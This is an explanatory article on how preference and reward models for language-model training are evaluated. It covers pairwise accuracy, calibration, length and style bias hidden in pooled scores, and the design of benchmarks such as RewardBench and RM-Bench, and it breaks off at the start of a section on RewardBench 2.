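# Testing preference models against human judgement: why quality and length evaluation sets can disagree

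## What is a preference model, and what does its accuracy measure?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two AI responses to the same request people would prefer. The responses come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes responses, a preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Researchers also use preference models to rank finished systems, because running a program costs far less than paying people to compare responses. A systematic error in a preference model can therefore affect a chatbot's behaviour or the order of a leaderboard.

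In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use "preference model" for two kinds of model. A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a number. A language model acting as a judge takes the prompt and two responses and outputs a winner. Both are substitutes for human choices.

### How people compare two responses

In the simplest setup, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Real projects use more elaborate procedures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia. Two different language models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and three to five people independently judged the pair. Each person chose among seven options (either response could be slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid) and wrote a sentence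 or two to justify the choice.

Wang and colleagues then combined the judgements of each pair into one label. They dropped every pair that anyone had marked as having no valid response. For the rest, they put the judgements on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if any of those three differed by more than two points. The label was the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. For example, judgements of 1, 1 and −1 average to a third, which rounds to zero, a tie. The team left ties out when it trained reward models.

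Most projects also discard the strength of the preference. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that common practice is to keep only its direction, recorded as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference, and weighted them equally.

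A response labelled "chosen" was judged better than the alternative shown, but it is not necessarily correct. In an example Wang and colleagues gave their annotators, a user asks who won Euro 2024. One response names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should choose the Spain response, even though it has two errors and the other has one, because the user asked about the winner. Both responses contain errors, and the label doesn't record them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cautions that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

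### How a reward model learns from the pairs

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, the score r. Nobody tells the model what score a response deserves. The only information it gets is which response in each pair people chose, and a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects scores to choices:

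P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would pick A in about 82 of 100 such comparisons. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference. A score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, which is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

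Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people made. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. It adjusts the model's parameters over many thousands of pairs to raise the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The loss has no separate term for correctness or tone. Any property of the text that helps separate chosen from rejected responses will lower the loss, including length, which predicts many labels.

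The method has changed little since the early work. To build its reward model, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adds one linear layer to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and trains it on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective. A single pass through the data worked best. The paper treats the score as a proxy for the quality of a response. The Bradley-Terry formula is itself an approximation, because it assumes that one number per response is enough to explain annotators' choices. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

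### Using a language model as the judge

The alternative needs no training on human comparisons. A researcher gives a general-purpose language model judging instructions, the user's question and both responses, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt of this kind from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. It instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the responses, and to answer A, B or a tie. Whether a judge follows the instruction to ignore length has to be tested. Several chatbot evaluations use judges of this kind, including AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench.

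Wang and colleagues also trained language models to write an analysis and then rate the responses, rewarding them more the closer their ratings came to human ratings. These "generative reward models" produce text like a judge but learn from human labels like a reward model. For testing, the practical difference is that a reward model gives a margin between two responses, while a judge that returns only a verdict does not.

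### Pairwise accuracy

Reward models and judges are both usually tested by their pairwise accuracy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model scores the two responses separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher. For a judge, the pair counts as a win if the judge picks the chosen response. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that are wins.

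Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the same definition in terms of signs: a reward model is right about a pair when its score difference has the same sign as the true difference in quality. The size of the difference drops out. Take two invented reward models and four pairs, with the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in each cell:

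| Pair | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +4.0 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +5.0 |
| 4 | −3.0 | −0.1 |

Both models rank three of the four pairs correctly, an accuracy of 75%. But model X gives the correct response a probability of only 52% to 55% in those three pairs, and it puts 95% on the wrong response in the fourth. Model Y is confident in the pairs it gets right and nearly undecided in the one it gets wrong. This difference doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect the average training loss, which is 1.23 for X and 0.20 for Y.

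Each pair has two possible answers, so accuracy should be compared with the 50% that guessing gives on average. An accuracy of 60% is modestly better than guessing. On a small set it may be no better, because guessing on 100 pairs usually gives an accuracy between 40% and 60%. The highest achievable accuracy can also be below 100%, because a model cannot match labels on which the annotators themselves disagree.

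Accuracy also means little on pairs the model trained on, because a large model can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold some pairs back and test only on those. Wang and colleagues held back 5% of each part of their data. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models to predict which of two scientific hypotheses human raters would prefer. At first, the data included pairs whose order followed from other pairs. For example, if raters put the first hypothesis above the second and the second above the third, comparing the first with the third adds nothing new. Accuracy came close to 90% on the training pairs but stayed below 60% on the test pairs. With the redundant pairs removed, the best of five candidate models peaked at about 61.5% on the test set.

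Testing a preference model on held-out pairs can detect memorisation but little else. The held-out pairs normally come from the same annotators, prompts and language models as the training pairs, so a shortcut that works on one set will work on the other.

### One label for many criteria

The labelling instructions also limit what accuracy can measure. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate every response on correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, simplicity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness. Annotators were told to base their final preference on overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. In most cases verbosity was not supposed to affect the preference directly, but length could still affect it indirectly, since irrelevant padding counted against clarity and a response too short to cover the question counted against completeness. If two responses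 otherwise seemed tied, annotators were told to lean slightly towards the shorter one.

The annotators' written justifications roughly show what influenced their choices. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words related to correctness in 49.4%, coherence in 49.5%, verbosity in 31.2% and complexity in 9.2%. These shares are probably too low, because the search covered only common words. The verbosity keywords also include "detailed" and "thorough", which annotators may have used to praise completeness rather than length.

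People's stated priorities are not enough to establish what their ratings measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first said how much various attributes of AI responses mattered to them, then rated responses from 21 language models. The analysis covered 29,347 of these responses. Helpfulness and factuality scored highest in the survey, averaging near 90 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures designed to match the surveyed attributes. These correlations do not establish causes, and the text measures are crude. Longer responses may also get higher ratings because they are more informative. The survey answers were still related to the ratings, since participants who prioritised an attribute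 favoured responses from models that other people perceived as strong on it.

The label on a pair of responses records only which one the annotator preferred, not why, and two annotators can give the same label for unrelated reasons. A preference model's accuracy rises when it agrees with the label, whether it detected the factual error that decided the annotator's choice or merely favored the longer response.

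### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers use "calibrated" for two different properties of a preference model, and a model can have one without the other.

Bharadwaj and colleagues build controlled pairs, in which two versions of a response differ mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon, and collect three human judgements on each pair in a sample. Their miscalibration rate is the share of these pairs on which the preference model disagrees with the human majority. If the majority's pick is used as the label, this rate equals 100% minus the model's pairwise accuracy on the same pairs.

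In statistics, calibration refers to probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a weather forecast: it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Applied to preference pairs, probability calibration means that preferences predicted with probability p are correct a fraction p of the time. To check this, researchers sort the predictions into bins and compare the average predicted probability in each bin with the observed frequency. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes a similar comparison, plotting accuracy against score difference alongside the Bradley-Terry formula's predicted curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident,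 meaning they were right somewhat more often than their probabilities implied.

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its miscalibration rate is high, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model that puts 60% on its preferred response in each of 1,000 controlled pairs, and matches the human majority in 600, has exactly the right probabilities but a miscalibration rate of 40%. A model that puts 99% on its preferred response every time, and matches the majority in 800, has a miscalibration rate of 20%, but its probabilities are far too confident. Real models are less extreme. Among reward models on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, Thies and colleagues found that better probability calibration went with higher accuracy, strongly though not perfectly. A judge that returns only a verdict has a miscalibration rate but no probabilities to check.

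## How can a high accuracy hide a failure on one criterion?

Pairwise accuracy is an average over all the pairs in a test, so good results on one kind of pair can make up for bad results on another. For length, the arithmetic is short. Divide the test into two length-sorted subsets: pairs whose chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and pairs whose chosen response is shorter. Let p be the share of pairs in the chosen-longer subset, a₁ the model's accuracy on that subset, and a₂ its accuracy on the chosen-shorter subset. Out of N pairs, the model gets pN × a₁ right in the chosen-longer subset and (1 − p)N × a₂ right in the other. Adding these and dividing by N gives the accuracy on the whole test, the pooled accuracy:

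A = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₂

A and p don't determine how accurate a model is on each type of pair. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test where the chosen response is longer in 58% of pairs. It could be right on every pair where the chosen response is shorter and on 48% of the pairs where it is longer. It could also be right on every pair where the chosen response is longer and on only 29% of the others.

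### What the length-only rule scores

The length-only rule always picks the longer response, regardless of content. It has a₁ = 100% and a₂ = 0%, so its pooled accuracy is p, the share of pairs in which people chose the longer response. The rule beats guessing whenever p is above 50%.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared a rule that only measures length with an ordinary reward model trained on each of three datasets. On WebGPT, the only one with direct human comparisons, in this case of long answers to open questions, the reward model scored 61.5%, less than six points above the rule's 55.7%. On technical answers from Stack Exchange, labelled by upvotes, the reward model scored 70% and the rule 59.6%. On RLCD, a set of dialogues with automatically generated preferences, the reward model scored 80% and the rule 63.1%.

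In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in about 155,000 more recent votes from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The shorter response won 40.3% of the votes. Some of the remaining pairs had equal lengths, so the length-only rule would score at most 59.7%. Driss and colleagues point out that this does not show that length caused the votes.

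The value of p depends on the collection of pairs, so selecting a subset can change it a great deal. Driss and colleagues also tested automatic methods for picking the most useful training pairs. In the top tenth of the data as ranked by one method, TracIn, the shorter response won 80.6% of the time. On pairs like those, the length-only rule would score at most 19.4%.

Changing the mix of pairs can therefore change a model's pooled accuracy without any change to the model. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows this for a different attribute, informativeness, using AI judges that compare answers about images. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers removed pairs until that share reached 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. If the two scores were exactly 65% and 51%, the formula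 would give an accuracy of about 90% on pairs where the more informative answer was right and 12% on pairs where it was wrong.

### Reward models that hardly used the prompt

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2025), Cai, Zhu and colleagues looked for the same problem in six reward models. They trained the models on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked alternative replies. For each opening prompt in English, they used the top-ranked reply as the chosen response and the second-ranked reply as the rejected response. They kept a tenth of the data for evaluation.

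The chosen response was longer in 59.78% of the test pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer response would get that score. The six reward models scored between 56.25% and 63.86%, and three of them did worse than this rule. But the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 368 pairs, where a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

Cai and colleagues then changed the prompts but kept the responses and labels the same. In one version, they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt". In another, they gave each pair of responses a prompt that belonged to a different pair. A model that judged how well a response answers the question should have done much worse. Instead, accuracy ranged from 58.15% to 65.22% with empty prompts, and five of the six models scored slightly higher than before. With shuffled prompts, it ranged from 56.25% to 64.40%.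 In 85% to 92% of pairs, each model also picked the same response as it had with the real prompt.

This shows that the prompt had little influence on the verdicts, but not what did influence them. Some responses are worse whatever the question was, because they are garbled or break off halfway, and a model could notice that without a prompt. The evidence about length comes from two further checks. When Cai and colleagues plotted reward against response length, they found a strong linear relationship in all three versions of the test. They also broke down accuracy on the original test by the difference in length. These are the results for the reward model built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba:

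| Length of chosen response minus length of rejected response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −100 or below | 9.10% |
| −100 to −50 | 6.06% |
| −50 to 0 | 38.96% |
| 0 to 50 | 84.40% |
| 50 to 100 | 89.79% |
| 100 or above | 95.52% |

This model's pooled accuracy was 62.77%, but when people preferred a much shorter response, it agreed with them less than 10% of the time. The two larger models in the same breakdown, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, agreed with people about 18% of the time in those cases and about 88% of the time when people preferred a much longer response.

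Cai and colleagues did not publish accuracies for the two length-sorted subsets, but these can be estimated. Each percentage must come from a whole number of pairs, and the six rows fit groups of 33, 33, 77, 109, 49 and 67 pairs, with 3, 2, 30, 92, 44 and 64 correct verdicts. By this calculation, the model was right on 200 of the 225 pairs where people chose the longer response (89%) and on 35 of the 143 pairs where they chose the shorter one (24%). It picked the longer response in about 84% of all pairs, while people did so in about 60%.

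These derived figures are approximate. They give a pooled accuracy of 63.9% instead of the published 62.77%, a difference of four pairs, and the 225 pairs probably include five whose responses had equal lengths. Both problems are too small to matter when the gap is about 64 points. After these tests, Cai and colleagues built separate evaluation sets for quality and for length instructions.

### Similar accuracy with different errors

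Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did publish both subset accuracies in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested them on about 5,000 pairs. The chosen response was the longer one in 58% of these pairs. To correct each model for length, they trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They then trained the reward model further to make its scores less correlated with that prediction, while still rewarding agreement with the human labels.

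| Reward model | Pooled | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before correction | 70.14% | 80.72% | 56.88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after correction | 69.75% | 73.60% | 65.70% |
| Gemma2-9B, before correction | 66.42% | 80.86% | 47.63% |
| Gemma2-9B, after correction | 67.34% | 69.07% | 66.38% |

(Pairs with equal lengths fall in neither subset, so the formula reproduces the pooled column only to within about 0.6 points.)

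Before correction, the Gemma model did worse than guessing on pairs where people had preferred the shorter response, yet its pooled accuracy was 66%. The correction cut the accuracy gap between the subsets from 33 points to less than 3, but raised pooled accuracy by less than a point. For Qwen, the gap fell from 24 points to 8, and pooled accuracy dropped by 0.4 points. A developer who compared the two Qwen models by pooled accuracy alone would see almost no difference and would slightly prefer the uncorrected one.

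### Does a gap between the subsets prove length bias?

Higher accuracy on chosen-longer pairs than on chosen-shorter pairs does not necessarily indicate length bias, although *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines length bias as accuracy on the first subset minus accuracy on the second. The pairs are sorted by which response a person chose. If longer responses are better more often than not, and people sometimes choose the worse response, then even the best possible predictor will be more accurate on the chosen-longer subset.

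In an invented test of 1,000 pairs, the longer response is better in 700 and the shorter one in 300. People pick the better response 70% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one.

| | People chose the longer response | People chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better (700 pairs) | 490 | 210 |
| Shorter response is better (300 pairs) | 90 | 210 |

A perfect judge of quality always picks the better response. Its pooled accuracy is 70%, and no predictor can be expected to beat that, because there is no way to foresee when a particular person will pick the worse response. People chose the longer response in 490 + 90 = 580 pairs, and the judge is right on 490 of these, or 84.5%. They chose the shorter response in 420 pairs, and the judge is right on 210, or 50%. The two accuracies differ by more than 34 points, although the judge never favours a response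 for its length.

People picked the worse response in half of the chosen-shorter subset, but in only 90 of the 580 cases in the chosen-longer subset.

In the invented test, the chosen response is the longer one 58% of the time, the same share as in the real test used by Zhao and colleagues. The perfect judge also has about the same pooled accuracy as their uncorrected Qwen model. Its gap is 34 points, larger than the 24 they measured, so an unbiased model could in principle have produced a gap as large as theirs. In a more extreme case, where two responses differ only in length and people favour the longer one 60% of the time, the best possible predictor is the length-only rule, which has a gap of 100 points.

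In the invented test, the gap disappears if each kind of response is better in exactly half of the pairs, or if people never pick the worse one. Real data is unlikely to meet either condition. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

Equal accuracy on the two subsets is therefore not always the right goal. To do better on the chosen-shorter pairs, the perfect judge would have to start picking some shorter responses that are worse. For every 100 verdicts it changed this way, it would gain about 30 correct answers and lose about 70.

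### Evidence that does point to bias

According to the published percentages, the corrected Qwen model lost correct verdicts on about 4.1% of all test pairs, where people had chosen the longer response, and gained them on about 3.7%, where people had chosen the shorter one. The Gemma model lost about 6.8% and gained about 7.9%. These are net changes calculated from the table, so some verdicts may have moved the other way. Still, each model gained roughly as many correct verdicts as it lost, whereas a perfect judge would have lost more than twice as many as it gained. Where the correction changed the verdict, the uncorrected models had mostly been picking longer responses that people did not clearly prefer, which is better evidence of length bias than the gap was.

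A more direct approach is to use questions with verifiable answers, so that the label does not depend on taste. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with grade-school mathematics. Each question has an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, which average 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model should score both correct answers above the incorrect one. If its accuracy changes when the verbose answer replaces the concise one, people's preference for detail cannot explain the change, because both answers are correct.

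If a reward model gives probabilities, it also helps to group the pairs by something known before anyone votes, such as the difference in length between the responses. Within each group, one can compare the average predicted probability that the longer response wins with how often it did win. In the invented test, a perfect judge that correctly accounted for how reliable people were would give the longer response an average probability of 58%, the same as the share it won. A model that consistently predicted more wins for longer responses than they got would be overvaluing length.

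Confident mistakes are informative for a similar reason. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference between the two responses in each training pair over several rounds of training. Most differences stayed near zero. The vast majority of the models' strongly confident mistakes favoured the longer response. The perfect judge would also err more often towards longer responses, but it would never be more than 70% sure.

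A model can favour longer candidates with little effect on its accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses a regression in which the log-odds of a verdict depend on the difference in length between the two candidates. On a test of utilitarian judgements, every model favoured the longer candidate, by 0.07 to 0.14 in log-odds per token. At 0.1 per token, ten extra tokens multiply the odds of choosing the longer candidate by about 2.7. Yet the estimated accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of the raw accuracy. This can happen when the preference for length corrects about as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

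### When the label leaves out the criterion

A pooled score can also hide failures unrelated to length. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 blinded comparisons in which clinicians picked the better of two AI answers to a medical question. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative rating meant a clinically meaningful failure. The researchers could check the vote against the same clinician's ratings in 5,168 comparisons.

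| Criterion | Chosen answer rated worse | Chosen answer rated worse or equal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available criteria. But where the two harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time (54 of every 58 votes, calculated from the table). The larger problem is that in 42% of comparisons the two answers had the same harmlessness rating, so something else decided the vote.

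A preference model tested on such votes gets the same credit for every pair it judges correctly. Suppose it is right on 95% of the pairs where the chosen answer was no safer, perhaps because it recognises clear writing, but on only 60% of the pairs where the chosen answer was safer. Its pooled accuracy would be 0.46 × 95% + 0.54 × 60%, or about 76%. A reader who saw only the pooled accuracy could not tell that the model was just modestly better than guessing on the pairs where the chosen answer was safer.

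Elhassan and colleagues go further and argue that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. They fitted one statistical model to the votes using response length, clarity and completeness, and another using the accuracy and harmlessness ratings. The surface model had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.588, and the safety model had 0.551. This is weak support for the claim, because the difference is small and the two groups of features overlap heavily, as a model with all the features scored only 0.731. Completeness is also a questionable "surface" feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning can harm a patient.

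The rankings of AI systems show a looser connection between preference and safety. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B ranked first by preference, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were negative, compared with 7.2% for second-place Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked next to last. The systems did not all face the same questions, so these figures cannot establish which is safest.

In electrocardiogram interpretation, 89.9% of responses failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health. An overall failure rate therefore depends on what share of the test's questions involve electrocardiograms, just as pooled accuracy depends on p.

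Checking for such failures requires information beyond the votes. Anyone can measure response lengths in an existing dataset and sort the pairs by them. Elhassan and colleagues could check harmlessness only because clinicians had rated it separately.

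## How do public benchmarks divide their pairs?

Benchmark builders can create pairs that a collection lacks, which sorting existing pairs by length cannot do. They can choose which existing responses to pair, or have a language model write responses with a known difference, such as a planted error. Either way, the two responses may also differ in unintended ways that a preference model can use to predict the label.

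### RewardBench: a stronger model against a weaker one

RewardBench, the 2024 benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, uses both methods. It has nearly 3,000 pairs in four main sections, and a fifth section, Prior Sets, reuses about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. In the easiest part of the Chat section, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. Chat Hard consists mostly of trick pairs, such as a good answer to the prompt and a good answer to a slightly different prompt. Safety mainly pairs refusals with harmful answers, but it also includes some harmless prompts that the model should not refuse. Reasoning pairs working code with buggy code, and reference solutions to maths problems with a model's incorrect solutions.

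Pairing responses from a strong model and a weak one takes little effort, because the source of a response largely determines its label, though the team still checked the pairs by hand. But responses from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca also differ in length, formatting, vocabulary and tone. The maths pairs have a similar weakness. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that the chosen solutions often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after an "Answer" heading, so a model could identify the chosen solution by its format without checking the mathematics. The code pairs are much more closely matched, and many differ by only one or two tokens, the word pieces that language models process.

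*Foundational Autoraters* (2024) gives the share of pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one, which is what the length-only rule scores:

| Part of RewardBench | Length-only rule |
|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% |
| Safety | 41.9% |
| Reasoning, maths | 6.5% |
| Reasoning, code | 35.7% |

Always choosing the longer response gives an average accuracy of 42.9% over the four main sections, with maths and code counting equally within Reasoning. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, although the rule is right for almost four in five Chat pairs. Choosing the longer response in Chat and the shorter one everywhere else would average about 71.6%, or slightly less if some pairs have equal lengths. This requires knowing only which section a pair came from, which is usually clear from the prompt.

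### Why equal averages do not equalise pairs

Lambert and colleagues tried to control length in one subset of Chat, AlpacaEval Length, which has 95 prompts. They chose Llama 2 Chat 70B and Guanaco 13B, two models of very different quality whose responses had similar average lengths (1,790 and 1,774 characters, respectively). Llama's win rate on the AlpacaEval leaderboard was 92.66% and Guanaco's was 52.61%.

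The difference between two averages is the average of the individual differences, which here is 16 characters. Many different sets of pairs have that average. In these three invented sets, each number is the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one:

| Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average | Length-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | −200 | −200 | +664 | +16 | 25% |
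| +600 | −550 | +400 | −386 | +16 | 50% |
| +200 | +200 | +200 | −536 | +16 | 75% |

Length can therefore reveal the label even when the averages are similar. The averages also describe the source models, so they may differ for the 95 pairs that passed manual checking. To control length within pairs, the team would have had to match the lengths of the two responses to each prompt. Even then, a preference model could learn to tell Llama's style from Guanaco's.

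### How weighting can change a ranking

In most RewardBench sections, every pair counts equally towards the section score. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues gave the 447 maths pairs extra weight so that together they count as much as the 984 code pairs. The overall score is an average of the section scores, with Prior Sets at half weight because its data is noisy and its tasks are loosely defined. A pair in a small section therefore counts more towards the overall score. For example, one of the 358 Chat pairs counts about twice as much as one of the 740 Safety pairs.

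These choices can reverse the order of two models:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Published score | Without Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| stablelm-2-12b-chat | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 | 77.4 | 81.0 |

The last column is recalculated from the published section scores. RM-Mistral-7B leads in four of the five sections and has the higher published score. Without Prior Sets, stablelm moves ahead because of its large lead in Reasoning. Some later work, such as *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), averages only the four main sections.

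RewardBench is now mostly of historical interest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, list open reward models that score up to 95.1% on it. They found that raising scores from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### RM-Bench: the same error in three styles

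Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024; ICLR 2025) objected in *RM-Bench* that when a strong and a weak model write the two responses in a pair, a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In their benchmark, GPT-4o wrote most of the responses on both sides. For chat, it answered a factual question and then produced a version of the answer containing an error. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the error was present, and 183 of 519 prompts passed. For code and maths, the team sampled several GPT-4o responses to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For harmful requests, however, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer, so a reward model could again choose correctly by recognising which model wrote each response.

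In one example, the question is what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one differs only in using the word "entanglement" instead. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. With an added clause, the wrong answer scored 4.66.

GPT-4o's usual replies were detailed and used Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Liu, Yao and colleagues had it remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Each prompt thus has three correct and three incorrect responses, which give nine comparisons. These are the accuracies of one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, on the chat prompts:

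| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | 83.61% | 3.83% | 2.19% |
| Chosen: detailed | 99.45% | 66.12% | 49.73% |
| Chosen: detailed and formatted | 100.00% | 80.33% | 66.67% |

Three scores come from this grid:

- Normal accuracy averages the diagonal, where both responses have the same style. Here it is 72.1%.
- Easy accuracy averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style. Here it is 93.3%.
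- Hard accuracy averages the three cells above the diagonal, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Here it is 18.6%.

When both responses were concise, this model preferred the correct one for 153 of 183 prompts. When the incorrect response was detailed and the correct one concise, it preferred the correct one for only 7. The label depends on a checked error, as in the grade-school mathematics test, so this is stronger evidence of bias than a gap between length-sorted subsets. Every cell also uses the same prompts, so differences between questions cannot explain the result. One weakness is that a summary may drop content as well as words.

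The length difference also varies by subject. Correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one, while correct code responses average 503 and 628. Responses in the same style can also differ in length. Detailed incorrect chat responses average 406 tokens, 55 more than the detailed correct ones. If every more elaborate response were longer than every simpler one, the length-only rule would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. Its real scores must be less extreme, because some of these lengths are close.

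### What the 46.6% figure refers to

The abstract of *RM-Bench* reports that state-of-the-art models average only 46.6% under style interference, which is below chance. In the results, 46.6% is the hard accuracy of a single model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four subject areas. Its easy accuracy was 89.0% and its normal accuracy was 74.7%. Its overall average of 70.1% was the best of the nearly 40 models in the paper.

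It was not the best on the hard comparisons, however:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

SOLAR, a chat model that the team used as a reward model, did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. The "hard" comparisons are difficult for a model that favours elaborate responses but easier for one that favours plain responses. High accuracy on them is therefore not enough to show that a model ignores style; its accuracy on the easy comparisons should be similarly high. BTRM did better on the easy comparisons, but its average accuracy is almost the same as SOLAR's, so the averages hide this difference.

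Scores have risen a great deal since 2024. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 91.9% on easy, 85.7% on normal and 70.1% on hard comparisons. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for another model in that series, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Even with perfect easy and normal scores, that model would need a hard accuracy of at least 78.4% to reach this average. The finding that leading reward models fall below chance under style interference is therefore out of date. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. The original paper gives InternLM2-20B-Reward a hard accuracy of 50.7%, while *Patterning in Practice* gives it 62.8%.

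The average can also understate an improvement. *Patterning in Practice* applied a debiasing method to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, so the average rose only from 66.9% to 68.6%.

Length and Markdown are the only style features in the grid. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that one reward model strongly favoured code with no explanation, a bias their benchmark does not measure.

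### RewardBench 2: one correct response among four

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder by adding more rejected responses. For most of the 1,865 prompts, a reward model scores one chosen and three rejected responses, and it gets credit only if the chosen one scores highest. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper:

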